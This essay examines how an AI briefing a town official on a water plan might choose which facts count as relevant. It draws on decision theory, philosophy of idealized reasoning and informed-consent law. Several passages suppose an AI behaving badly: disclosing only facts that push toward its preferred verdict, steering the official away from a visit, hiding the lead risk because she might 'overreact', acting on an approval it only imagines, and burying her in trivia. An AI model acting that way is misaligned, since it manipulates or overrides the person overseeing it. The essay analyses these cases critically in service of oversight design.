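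The AI could tell the official that 97 of every 100 homes will stay within the legal limit for lead, or that three of every 100 will exceed it. If she would sign after reading the first version but refuse after reading the second, whether the fact would change her choice depends on how it is worded, so someone has to choose the wording before that question can be answered.

Brandt's requirement of ideal vividness does not settle the wording, because a photograph of one sick child and a map with three red dots among 97 white ones are both vivid. Sennett also asks why vividness, repetition and good timing belong in a procedure meant to use only facts and logic. Brandt drew his evidence from therapies that often combined facts with relaxation or hypnosis. He removed the relaxation and kept the vividness, without showing that the facts would still work.

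The official could instead read both sentences side by side, with a note that they mean the same, and the AI could count only the effect that remained. This works well for simple numbers, because once she sees that both sentences describe the same homes, she has to decide how much those homes matter to her. It is less useful for a table, a photograph and a visit to the district, because they are not equivalent. The visit would teach her things that no table contains, but it might also make her forget the rest of the town. Loeb, who also objects to Brandt over how facts are presented, concludes that theories of this kind fail because of their causal approach.

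### What the person already knows

The effect of a fact also depends on what else the person knows. Suppose a revised plan includes replacing every old pipe in the affected district before the wells open. The official might then react as follows.

| What the official knows | Her verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither the lead nor the new pipes | Approve |
| Only the new pipes | Approve |
| Only the lead | Refuse |
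| Both | Approve |

If she starts out knowing neither fact, the lead is relevant, because learning about it would turn her against the plan. The new pipes are irrelevant, because she would approve whether or not she knew about them. An AI that tested each fact separately against her present knowledge would tell her only about the lead, and she would refuse a plan that she would approve if she knew both facts.

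The AI can fix this by testing again after each fact it adds. Once the lead is in the file, the new pipes become relevant, and adding them restores her approval. But the AI would have to continue until no further facts would change her mind, as with Kawall's sufficient set, and the causal test would then no longer be an alternative to the full-information standard. If the AI stops sooner, it risks omitting a fact that would reverse the result.

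Baker raises the problem of prior knowledge to defend the argument that an agent who foresees all her own actions cannot deliberate about them. A defender of Smith might answer that the idealized agent need not know her own future action because it is not a relevant fact. Baker replies that it can be relevant on the Williams test. Learning some fact might lead a person to change course, but it might have no effect if she were already convinced of what she would do. Knowing her own future action therefore alters her dispositions, and in a theory of this kind, being relevant just means altering dispositions.

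The water AI could create this situation by accident. Suppose the first page of the official's file says the AI sees a 98% probability that she will approve the plan. If she makes up her mind when she reads that, she may read about the lead without reconsidering. The designers have good reason to leave the prediction out, but that reason does not come from the causal test.

### Two facts about the water plan

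Suppose the official now knows about the lead and knows that a daily dose of inhibitor will prevent it. Two more facts are true.

The treatment works has run out of chemicals twice in the past ten years, each time for about a week. She reads this and is unmoved, because she thinks of chemical supplies as the operations manager's business. It ought to matter to her, because she wants the children to be healthy and their protection depends on a dose that the town has twice been unable to give.

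The other fact is that some of the river water the town drinks today has passed through the sewage works of a town upstream. Treatment removes anything harmful, and years of test results confirm it. The official is disgusted to learn about the sewage and becomes much keener on the wells, though the river water is as safe as she had thought.

The causal test includes the sewage in her file and excludes the chemical shortages, and both results seem wrong. Williams's wording helps with the shortages if "disposed" means disposed after thinking the matter through, because her concern for the children would then lead her to take the shortages seriously. It does not help with the sewage, because her wish to avoid disgusting things is as much an existing desire as her wish to protect children.

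### Effects that survive reflection

A natural fix is to count only the effects that survive reflection. But if reflection only means spending longer on the question, the official could think about the plan all week without connecting the chemical shortages to the lead, and her disgust at the river might last for years. If it means reflecting well, she will make the connection and stop treating clean water as dirty, but then the designers need a standard of good thinking, which Brandt had hoped to do without.

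Piper describes the same choice by comparing Brandt with John Stuart Mill, who ranked pleasures by the preferences of people who had experienced both kinds. Piper distinguishes a democratic interpretation, in which a pleasure is higher because the informed majority chooses it, from an elite interpretation, in which experience has taught the majority to recognize that it is higher. Piper holds that Mill intended the elite interpretation for pleasures and that Brandt chose the democratic one for desires, so that any desire that survives cognitive psychotherapy, for whatever reason, counts as rational. To adopt the elite interpretation, Brandt would have had to explain what makes a desire's content rational and how people recognize it, and Piper thinks this would have meant giving up his whole method of justification.

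The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone can justify idealization without assuming a right answer. In an example that Sobel discusses, it makes sense to put new batteries in a watch only because the correct time does not depend on the watch.

Sobel replies with the example of a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful experimenter might clean the taster's palate between samples, vary their order and make sure that she is equally hungry each time. These precautions ensure that she is reacting to the ice cream and not to something else, such as the taste of toothpaste. The experimenter can take them without hoping for a particular result or assuming that the taster ought to prefer some flavour.

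Sobel is defending idealization in general, but the reply suggests a better repair to the causal test, which is to count a fact's effect only if it comes from a more accurate picture of the options. The AI could partly check this by asking the official, before and after telling her about the sewage, how many people the river water makes ill each year. If her estimate was about right before and is far too high afterwards, the fact has misled her, and its effect should not count. If her estimate is still right and she is still disgusted, she dislikes the river water as it really is. The town might object that her disgust is a poor basis for public policy, but that is an objection to her values, which a partial-information standard does not change.

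Accuracy cannot be the whole test, because the serial numbers also make the official's picture of the plan slightly more accurate. The repaired test therefore keeps the causal condition. A fact is relevant if it would change her inclination once she understood it accurately and reasoned soundly from what she already cares about. This includes the chemical shortages and excludes the serial numbers. It also excludes the sewage if learning about it would sway her only by giving her a false picture of the river.

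The repaired test depends on standards for accurate belief and sound reasoning, so it is not value-free in the way Brandt wanted. Piper would not consider this a great loss, since Piper observes that Brandt's own procedure already favoured self-scrutiny over spontaneity and the intellect over the emotions, and holds that rational discussion is impossible without some commitments of this kind.

Neither standard refers to the right verdict on the water plan, so the earlier circularity does not return as long as "sound reasoning" is defined narrowly. It can include the inference that a missed dose lets lead into the water. If the designers also included how heavily the official ought to weigh lead against water bills, they would be deciding the case for her and then listing the facts that led to their decision. For the same reason, they could not use the test against a drinker who understands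 what alcohol is doing to him, reasons soundly and still prefers oblivion.

Even with the repair, the test does not distinguish changes of mind that matter from those that do not. Suppose two suppliers' pumps are equally good, but the official would switch to the other supplier if she learned that its factory was in her home town. If she cares about her home town, that fact passes the test just as the lead does.

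## Relevant facts as those that would improve the decision

Decision theory distinguishes the fact about the lead from the fact about the home-town factory by how much better the official's choice is likely to turn out if she learns each one before deciding. Learning about the factory might make her switch to an equally good pump, which gains her at most the satisfaction of buying locally, whereas learning about the lead could save a district from harm. Relevance is then a matter of degree, and the AI can fill her file with the facts that score highest.

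Decision analysts call this expected gain the value of information. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the theory in a 1966 article, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's theory of communication had measured information by probabilities alone. Howard objected that a decision maker also needs to consider consequences, since Shannon's measure gives the same weight to news of losing all your assets in the stock market as to news of eating whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely.

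Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity X before the choice. X is worth the difference between what the decision maker can expect with the clairvoyant's help and without it:

VOI(X) = E[ max over a of E(u(a) | X) ] − max over a of E(u(a))

Here a ranges over the available actions, u(a) is the utility of taking action a, and E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected utility when the decision maker sees X before picking the best action, and the second is the expected utility when she has to pick one without seeing X.

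### The water plan in numbers

Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the official if it works and −8 if it fails. Refusing is worth 0. She gives the plan an even chance of working, so approving is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 on average, and she should approve. If she could learn the outcome beforehand, she would approve only when the plan was going to work, and could expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Knowing the outcome is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4.

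That figure is also a ceiling, as Howard pointed out about clairvoyance in general. No survey or expert opinion about whether the plan will work can be worth more than 4 to her. Less reliable sources are worth less, and some are worth nothing:

| Source | After a good result | After a bad result | Expected utility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Test that is right 55% of the time | Approve | Approve | 1 | 0 |
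| Test that is right 80% of the time | Approve | Refuse | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Clairvoyant | Approve | Refuse | 5 | 4 |

The official should approve whenever the chance of success is above 4 in 9, or about 44%. A bad result from the weaker test lowers the chance only to 45%, so she should approve whatever the result. The result is still relevant on Brandt's definition, because it would change how strongly she leans towards approving, but it is irrelevant on the decision-theoretic criterion because it would not change what she should do.

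The calculation also handles the two facts that the causal test got wrong. The treatment works' record of running out of chemicals raises the chance that lead will reach the taps, so it can have value even if the official shrugs when she reads it, because the formula assumes that she responds to each fact in the best way. The sewage upstream does not change any estimate of illness, so it has no value unless her utility function includes her disgust.

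Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use the same formula to study people who make decisions with AI help. They measure how much a signal could improve a person's decisions beyond the information those decisions already reflect, if the signal were used ideally. This gives an upper limit on the improvement, however the person actually thinks. A high score shows that a fact could help the official, but she may need an explanation before it does.

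### Why free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts his example of a bet on a horse named Eclipse. One probability that Eclipse will win is based only on the champion jockey, and another is based on many further facts about the race. If each is correct relative to its evidence, it is unclear why the second is the better guide.

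The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility. In the official's case, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose she would approve if she learned nothing more. She could also run a free test and approve whatever it showed, and this would give her the same expected utility.
2. After each possible result, the best action is at least as good as approving.
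3. If she takes the best action after each result, her expected utility is therefore at least as high as if she had never run the test.

The gain is zero only if the same action is best whatever the result, as with the 55% test. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar before his death in 1930, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), but the note stayed in his papers for decades. Torsell identifies a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

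The same result can be seen by graphing the official's best expected utility against p, the chance that the plan will work. Her best expected utility is the larger of 0 and 18p − 8, so the graph is flat up to p = 4/9 and then rises, which makes it convex. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem has a convex curve of this kind. Information could move her estimate of p up or down from its present value, and on a convex curve the average height of the possible points is never below the height at their average.

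The theorem is about expected results, so learning a true fact can still lead to a worse actual result. In Howard's main example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by 1/96. But in a second article, Howard calculated a 7 in 32 chance that the company would earn less than it would have without knowing its cost. For example, it might learn that its cost is low, reduce its bid, and win a contract that it would have won anyway at the higher price.

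Good's theorem also needs assumptions that often fail for real people. London and Mohseni (2025) list several in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. The information must cost nothing, the agent must stick to her plan for using it, and her choice must not alter the probabilities of the states that determine how each action turns out. Her probabilities must also meet some technical conditions. The proof also assumes that she updates them correctly and then picks the best action. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false".

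The cost assumption fails as soon as the official starts reading, because she has only a week. She may also draw the wrong conclusion from a true report. For this reason, *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) allows the value of information to be negative when estimating it for human decision-makers.

Information can also harm the person who has it by changing how other people act. Suppose the town has not yet agreed a price with the contractor, and he learns that the official has read a survey giving the old mains less than a year. He knows that she cannot walk away, so he raises his price, and she might have done better without the survey. London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such responses can make information harmful. The person supplying the information may also react. *In Simple Communication Games,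 When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver? (2020)* gives conditions under which someone who relies on another party's messages always benefits from learning something first. Outside those conditions, learning it can leave them worse off. So an official who commissions her own survey before asking an adviser with different aims could end up worse off if the adviser changes what he tells her.

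Most of these problems disappear if the briefing is only imagined, since an imagined official has no deadline and no contractor reacts to what she reads. But Good's theorem then supports the full-information standard, because she never loses by receiving another fact without any drawback. The value-of-information test lets the AI leave out facts that would add nothing. To leave out facts of small but positive value, the AI needs some drawback to weigh against them, and such drawbacks arise only with a real reader.

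### Facts that matter only together

Suppose the plan works only if the pumps and pipes are both old or both new. Each is equally likely to be old or new, independently of the other.

| | Old pipes | New pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Old pumps | Works | Fails |
| New pumps | Fails | Works |

If the official learns only that the pumps are new, the plan still has an even chance of working, because the pipes may be old or new. She approves it, as she would have anyway, so the fact is worth nothing. The same is true if she learns only about the pipes. If she learns both facts, she knows whether the plan will work, and her expected utility rises from 1 to 5, so the two facts together are worth 4.

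An AI that scored facts one at a time would leave both out. Repeating the test after each addition helped in the earlier case because the lead was relevant by itself, and adding it to the file made the replacement pipes relevant. It does not help here because neither fact is relevant by itself, so neither is ever added.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements if each becomes more valuable when the other is available, and substitutes if each becomes less valuable. They require this to hold in every decision problem, but the idea also applies to a single one. For Howard's company, knowing its own cost and knowing the lowest rival bid are mild complements, worth 1/96 and 27/96 separately and 29/96 together. Substitutes are common too. If two laboratories send the official the same result from the 80% test,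 either report alone is worth 2.2, and the second adds nothing to the first. A filter that judges each fact separately would include both reports but leave out the pumps and the pipes.

Relevance therefore belongs to sets of facts, and there are far too many sets to check. Three hundred facts make 44,850 pairs and roughly 2 × 10^90 sets in all. The AI can avoid most of this work by starting with the full list and removing one fact at a time. After each removal it recalculates the official's expected utility, and it puts the fact back if the figure has dropped. Suppose the full list includes the pump type, the pipe type and the two laboratory reports. Removing the pump type lowers the value of the file from 4 to 2.2, because the official would have to rely on the reports, so the AI puts it back. It keeps the pipe type too. Removing the reports changes nothing, because the pump and pipe types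 already settle whether the plan will work, so both reports are left out. After three hundred checks, the file is as valuable as the full list and removing any remaining fact would make it less valuable, though a shorter file of equal value may exist. But as with Kawall's sufficient set, the AI must first work out what the official should do if she knew everything it knows.

The AI could also merge the two facts into one and report that the pumps and pipes do not match. That sentence is worth 4 by itself, so a fact's score depends partly on how someone divides the information. If the merging continues, the most valuable single fact is always that the plan will work or that it will fail. A file containing only that sentence would score as well as any other, but the official would have no way to check it.

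### Whose probabilities and whose values

The AI can compare some sources of information without knowing anything about the official. Suppose one laboratory sends her its results and another sends her the same results with some readings scrambled at random. The clean copy is at least as good for any purpose. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) states a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that one source is more valuable than another in every decision problem exactly when the other is a garbled version of it.

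Few pairs of facts are related in this way. One of Wang's examples has three possible states of the world. One source reveals whether the first state is true, and another reveals whether the third is. Which source is better depends on which state the decision maker needs to identify. Similarly, neither a corrosion survey nor a survey of household incomes is a garbled version of the other, so their ranking depends on how much the official cares about lead and about bills, and on what she already thinks is likely. Someone therefore has to supply a utility function and a probability distribution for the test.

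Even when both are fixed, the gain can be measured in more than one way. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares the rise in expected utility with the most a person should pay for the information. Unless the utility function is a straight line, the two measures can rank sources differently when they bear on different decisions. This would matter if the official had one evening to read about both the water plan and the school budget.

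The official's own probabilities are a poor basis for choosing the facts in a file meant to correct her mistakes. If she is certain that well water is harmless, she expects an answer about lead to change nothing, so by her estimate the question has no value. Using the AI's probabilities avoids this, but the AI may already know the answer. If it knows that the pumps and pipes do not match, it expects her to lose 8 by approving, so it sees great value in telling her. If it knows that they do match, it expects her to approve anyway and sees no value in telling her. An AI that followed these estimates would disclose facts only when they moved her towards the verdict it already favoured. The reasoning would be circular again, with the AI's opinion in place of the right answer.

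The AI can avoid this by scoring questions instead of answers. Guo and colleagues distinguish the average value of a signal over all its possible results from the value of one particular result. The AI could score each question by that average, using the probabilities it assigned before running its simulations, and then tell the official the answer to every question that scored well, whatever the answer was.

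The choice of values is harder. Suppose the AI uses the official's current values, and she has never thought about what six years of dug-up streets would mean for someone in a wheelchair. If she spent a day with a resident who uses one, she would come to care much more about the streets and refuse the plan. Her current values give that new concern no weight. They make approving worth 1 and refusing worth 0, so her refusal counts as a loss of 1. An AI that maximized this measure would have a reason to keep her from making the visit.

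One reply is that the partial-information standard is supposed to leave her values alone. That is reasonable if the visit would convert her to a new outlook, but it may instead show her what she has always cared about. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and think they can only divide it or fight over it. When they think more carefully about dividing it, the arborist realizes that he mainly wants the seeds and the baker that she wants the rind, so both do better without acquiring new tastes.

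London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values in this way has positive expected utility. Their main condition is that the value a person now gives an option equals the average value she expects to give it after thinking it through. For example, "approve" may cover starting the pipe work in the north of the town or in the south. The official thinks one is worth 3 to her and the other −1, but has not worked out which, so approving without further thought is worth 1. Once she works it out, she can choose the one worth 3. If the AI treats her values as partly unknown to her, it can credit facts that help her work them out. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, so their theorem can't be used to score a visit that would transform hers.

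The AI could use its own estimate of her values instead, but if it already knew those values, it would learn nothing new from her approval. For example, if it knew that she valued success at 10 and failure at -8, it could work out that she should approve whenever the chance of success is above 4 in 9. Designers want her approval because they doubt that the AI knows these numbers, yet the AI seems to need them before she approves, in order to apply the relevance test.

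### Narrowing the estimate in rounds

This circle would be vicious if the AI had to know her values as precisely to choose the facts as to choose the verdict. It usually does not. Suppose the AI knows that success is worth 10 to her but knows only that failure would cost her between 4 and 20. With the chances still even, the results are:

| Cost of failure to her | Best choice without more facts | Value of the pump and pipe types together | Value of the 55% test |
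|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Approve | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | Approve | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | Either | 5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | Refuse | 5 | 0.05 |
| 20 | Refuse | 5 | 0 |

The AI cannot tell whether she should approve, because that depends on whether she would lose more or less than 10 from a failure. But anywhere in the range, the pump and pipe types are worth at least 2 to her and serial numbers are worth nothing, so her file should include the types and leave out the serial numbers. The only doubt is whether to include the weak test, which is never worth more than 0.5. When the payoffs are unclear, Guo and colleagues similarly check their results across a family of scoring rules.

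The AI could therefore work in rounds. It starts with a wide range of values that fit the official's earlier decisions and discloses every fact that would be worth knowing under at least one of them. It then asks her questions, uses the answers to narrow the range, and scores the remaining facts again. It stops when no undisclosed fact would be worth much to her under any values still in the range.

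Suppose nobody can find out the pump and pipe types, and the AI has to decide whether to report the 55% test. It first tells her what failure would involve, including the lead, because otherwise she would be judging a milder failure than the real one. Then it asks whether she would approve at a 50% chance of success. If she says yes, her loss from failure is less than 10. If she would also approve at 45%, her loss is less than about 8.2, and the test has no value for her. These two answers are enough for the AI to decide, even though it still does not know her exact loss.

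The rounds work only if the first range includes the official's real values. Suppose the wells would disturb an old burial ground. She would care a great deal about this, but the AI's model of her doesn't include that concern. The burial ground then scores zero for every set of values in the range, so the AI never mentions it, and her answers about lead and bills never reveal the omission. The AI could become more confident in its estimate without getting any closer to what she wants. London and Mohseni allow for options that nobody has thought of by adding a catch-all to the agent's list, but this doesn't identify what those options are. The official needs some way to bring up the burial ground herself, such as a list of everything the AI left out or a question about what else she would want to know.

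The disclosures may also change her values instead of revealing them. If photographs of lead poisoning raise the harm she assigns to failure from 8 to 12, the AI will choose the next round's facts based on the 12. Had it started with photographs of families struggling to pay their water bills, the process might have reached a different result. London and Mohseni's condition suggests a partial check. Before each round, the AI could describe the next batch of material in general terms and ask the official which way she expects it to shift her values. If she is only finding out what she already values, she should not expect a shift in any particular direction, because she would already have taken it into account. If she expects the photographs to make her more afraid of lead than she now thinks reasonable, the AI should not treat her answers after seeing them as better evidence of her values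 than her earlier answers.

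## Relevant facts as those a person could reasonably be expected to consider

The causal test requires predicting how the official would react to each fact, and calculating the value of information requires estimating her probabilities and values. A relevance test can avoid both by relying on a public norm, a shared expectation about what people in her position should look into before they decide. In the United States, for example, people expect a careful house buyer to hire an inspector. Mould that any inspector would find is therefore relevant to the purchase, however the buyer feels about mould. Likewise, the official's file should contain whatever a conscientious official would look into before approving a water plan.

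### A respectable amount of reasoning

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus developed a version of this view in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). He worked in a tradition that asks how moral and political rules can bind people who are free and equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the tradition's answer is that a society can rightly impose a rule on people if they accept the arguments for it "at some level of idealization". Gaus therefore had to specify how far to idealize them.

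Gaus started from the demands people make of each other. Baccarini (2013) explains in *Having a Reason and Distributive Justice in The Order of Public Reason* that Gaus thought Betty can properly hold Alf to a moral rule only if Alf has sufficient reasons of his own to endorse it. Gaus's position lies between counting only the reasons Alf recognizes, which would ignore mistakes like taking petrol for gin, and counting all the reasons there are, some of which Alf has no way of discovering. Tyndal calls this position moderate idealization in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*. If the inhibitor's manufacturer is secretly close to bankruptcy, there is a reason to refuse the water plan, but the official does not have that reason.

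For Gaus, a reason is good if the person reaches it by following the rules of sound reasoning. A good reason is sufficient if a "respectable amount" of such reasoning would leave it undefeated, meaning she would find nothing that cancels it. The river's flooding gives the official a good reason to sign, but not a sufficient one if a little more thought would bring her to the lead.

A respectable amount of reasoning is what a normal conscientious person would do. She may rely on experts she has reason to trust, without repeating their work. Gaus admitted that the standard is "often vague and always contextual". Tyndal thinks some vagueness is unavoidable, because people could always reason further about a decision and where to stop is a matter of judgement.

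Gaus illustrates the view with a bridge that looks unsafe. An ordinary walker who reasons well will decide not to cross, and Gaus says the walker has no reason to cross. A civil engineer who has just finished a study showing that the bridge is much safer than it looks does have a reason. Under a full-information standard, both should cross.

Gaus rejected full idealization partly because it moves too far from the actual person. If Betty can show only that a flawless, all-knowing Alf would accept a rule, she has justified it to that imagined person and not to Alf. Thinking also takes time and effort, and Gaus did not believe rationality requires people to keep looking for less and less accessible reasons.

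Gaus also doubted that full rationality would resolve much disagreement. Richard Arneson, a critic of Gaus, holds that reasonable people will not disagree once they are fully informed. In Baccarini's summary, Gaus replies that perfect reasoners would agree only if they began with the same beliefs and values, or if their starting points made no difference. Gaus thinks neither is likely, because people revise their beliefs in light of the ones they already hold, and the order of the revisions affects the result. Baccarini thinks this claim is more controversial than Gaus's argument requires, and cites Keith Lehrer's work showing that people can converge if they keep exchanging views and give each other's judgement some weight.

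The point about order matters even for an AI with one principal, which doesn't need different people to agree. If an all-knowing official would approve the plan after thinking first about floods but refuse it after thinking first about debt, the full-information standard doesn't give the AI a single verdict to follow.

Critics have asked why Gaus's idealization stops where it does. In a passage that Baccarini quotes, the political theorist J. Donald Moon points out that a person could take a doctorate in political theory and come to see his belief in God or the free market as a childish fantasy. Others set a lower standard than Gaus. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* discusses Kevin Vallier's view that a person is justified in holding a reason if her fellow citizens find that she makes "no gross epistemic error" in affirming it. *Reactive Attitudes, Moral Autonomy,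 and Rationalized Evil in Gerald Gaus's Theory* (Bláhová 2026) defends Gaus against two recent critics who think that his test, on one reading, is either replaceable or counterintuitive.

Gaus's standard may also be too low for some of the choices an AI would make. In *On Theorizing about Public Reason* (2013), he says that people need not think a moral rule is the best one, only that it does not conflict too deeply with their own convictions. That is sensible for rules that everyone has to share, but an official choosing among five water plans wants a good one, and a respectable amount of reasoning might give her reasons to accept all five.

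### Which facts she should have known

Tyndal objects that Gaus measures the wrong thing. The engineer at the bridge has a reason to cross because he has a study, and he may have reasoned no longer than the ordinary walker. Gaus speaks of reasoning with the available information but never says which of it a person must take into account.

Requiring a respectable amount of information would not help. A woman could spend six hours reading Wikipedia and still miss the one fact she needed, that her father is in hospital, because she never listened to a voicemail. Requiring all accessible information would be too much, because anyone with an internet connection can access far more than they could process. Tyndal notes that this would push the view back towards full idealization.

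He also considers requiring only reasonable effort. This seems fair at the bridge, where the walker knows what question he faces, but someone can make a reasonable effort and still miss the crucial fact. We would still need to know whether she should have found it.

Tyndal's own criterion makes a person responsible for a piece of information if she is aware of a decision that calls for it and at least one of these conditions also holds:

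- Her society or profession expects people like her to know it, and it would reveal a reason crucial to the decision.
- She has learned from a generally reliable source how to find it.
- She has made a commitment that includes finding it, as when a husband agrees to manage the family's bills.
- The decision is exceptionally important and she has time to investigate thoroughly, so that others can reasonably expect her to find it.

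In one of Tyndal's examples, Susan buys a house without an inspection and later discovers mould. She had a reason not to buy it, because American home-buying standards made her responsible for finding out about the mould. In another version, she hires an inspector, who finds nothing, but chemicals from a nearby laundry have corroded the water line. An environmental report would have led her to the problem, but custom does not require buyers to order one, so the corrosion did not give her a reason not to buy. It would have given her one if the inspector had told her that a neighbour had the same trouble and that the report would show whether her house was affected.

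Professional standards work the same way. Tyndal discusses Holly Smith's case of a doctor who, in 1954, blinded a premature baby by giving her too much oxygen. The latest issue of his medical journal had described the danger, but he had not read it. Smith assumes that he should have read it. Tyndal asks why, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the profession expected doctors to read that journal.

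The criterion handles much of the water plan well. If engineers routinely test a new source for its effect on old pipes, the lead belongs in the file, and no custom requires anyone to read the pumps' serial numbers. The criterion gives less guidance on the treatment works' record of running out of chemicals. If no custom covers that record, it can qualify only because the decision is so important, but the condition about importance depends on what others can "reasonably" expect the official to find, which is what the criterion was supposed to explain. Tyndal does not claim that his list is complete, but this gap matters for an AI because the plans that most need an overseer are often important and unlike anything people have customs for.

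### The charge of authoritarianism

Tyndal wants the criterion because he worries about people who justify their demands with facts that others had no duty to know. He calls a demand authoritarian if it requires someone to follow a principle that she does not and cannot rationally endorse. Suppose Q insists that P act in a certain way because P would have seen the reason for it if P had attended a public lecture. Unless P had some responsibility to attend, Q's demand has no legitimate authority.

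Gaus thought that moderate idealization avoided this charge because it appeals to the person's own reason. On his account, Betty tells Alf to live as he would see fit if he reasoned adequately. Baccarini reports David Enoch's reply that people can find this insulting too. A religious community may resent outsiders who announce what follows from its own beliefs, because they imply that its members have not thought properly about what they value most. As a safeguard, Gaus had argued in an earlier book that Betty may overrule Alf about his own reasons only if her case is beyond reasonable doubt, which it rarely is on complicated moral questions.

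An AI could easily make the demand that worries Tyndal. Suppose the official refuses the water plan, and the AI calculates that she would have approved it after studying hydrology for two years. If the AI starts drilling, it acts on the approval of someone she had no duty to become. Tyndal's objection wouldn't apply if the AI explained the hydrology and waited for her answer, because he distinguishes informing people from demanding that they act. His criterion therefore matters most when the AI acts on a decision it only imagines her making. When it prepares a file for her to read, it can include facts that nobody would blame her for not knowing.

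### Patients

Courts have applied tests of this kind, but they usually ask what an adviser who knows a fact should pass on, while Tyndal asks what the person deciding should find out. In 1959 a neurosurgeon named Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with back pain, without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

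Most American courts at the time judged a doctor's silence about risks by the custom of the medical profession. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, Robinson (1972) rejected this standard, partly because he doubted that a clear custom existed and partly because the standard would let doctors control a decision that belongs to the patient. He also rejected literal "full" disclosure, because no doctor could discuss every remote risk and patients generally would not need it.

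Robinson thought patients should ideally hear about every risk they would consider significant, but doctors could hardly know what each patient would think. He therefore called a risk material, and required doctors to disclose it, if a reasonable patient would probably care about it when choosing whether to have the treatment. The doctor has to imagine that reasonable patient in the actual patient's circumstances, as far as the doctor knows them or ought to. The test also applies to a "cluster of risks", so it can cover facts that matter only together, like the types of the pumps and pipes. Even a tiny chance of death may be material, but doctors need not mention the risk of infection, because people of average sophistication know that every operation carries it.

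The question reached Britain's Supreme Court through the case of Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman just over five feet tall who was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Montgomery's obstetrician did not mention this risk to her. The obstetrician testified that the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small, and that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders stuck, he was deprived of oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy.

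The Scottish courts found for the health board because a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the obstetrician's silence. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Kerr and Reed (2015), in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, adopted a test close to Robinson's and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that the particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. This addition came from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye. Her operation carried a risk of blindness in the other, a risk that mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

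The courts also disagreed about which risk to assess. The Scottish judges considered the chance of a grave injury to the baby, which was very small. Kerr and Reed considered the chance that the baby's shoulders would stick at all, which was substantial. Stuck shoulders are an emergency in themselves and can injure the mother. Kerr and Reed added that whether a risk is material cannot be decided from percentages alone, since it also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment, and what the alternatives are.

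The test allows a doctor to withhold information if she reasonably believes it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not because the patient would then choose an option the doctor considers unwise. An AI that hid the lead because the official would "overreact" would be doing what the obstetrician did.

### Shareholders

In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court set the test for what companies must tell shareholders before a vote. National, a company that owned 34% of TSC, wanted to buy all of TSC's assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. One shareholder sued, complaining among other things that the statement omitted the fact that National's president chaired TSC's board.

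A lower court had counted every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The US Supreme Court thought this too loose, because managers who feared being sued could "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. It is enough that the fact would have carried real weight in the shareholder's deliberations, or significantly altered the "total mix" of available information, even if it would not have changed the vote.

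The statement had already disclosed that National held a 34% stake in TSC and that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. The Court therefore declined to rule that the chairmanship was so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree.

AI systems might also bury people in trivial information. If developers penalized a system heavily for every omission and never for padding, it would have the same incentive to do this as the managers.

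### A norm that exists before the verdict

Tests of this kind are not circular, because the norm exists before anyone reaches a verdict. We can know that Susan should have hired an inspector without knowing whether she should have bought the house. Ben-Moshe's modest ideal observer, by contrast, had to know the relevant facts but had no independent way to identify them.

Tyndal's wording does allow circularity. As a first approximation, he calls information relevant if a person needs it to discover the reasons there are. If the AI's designers then define those reasons by what an informed person would conclude, the definitions of relevant information and reasons depend on each other. They can avoid this by relying on the parts of his criterion that refer to customs, reliable sources and commitments.

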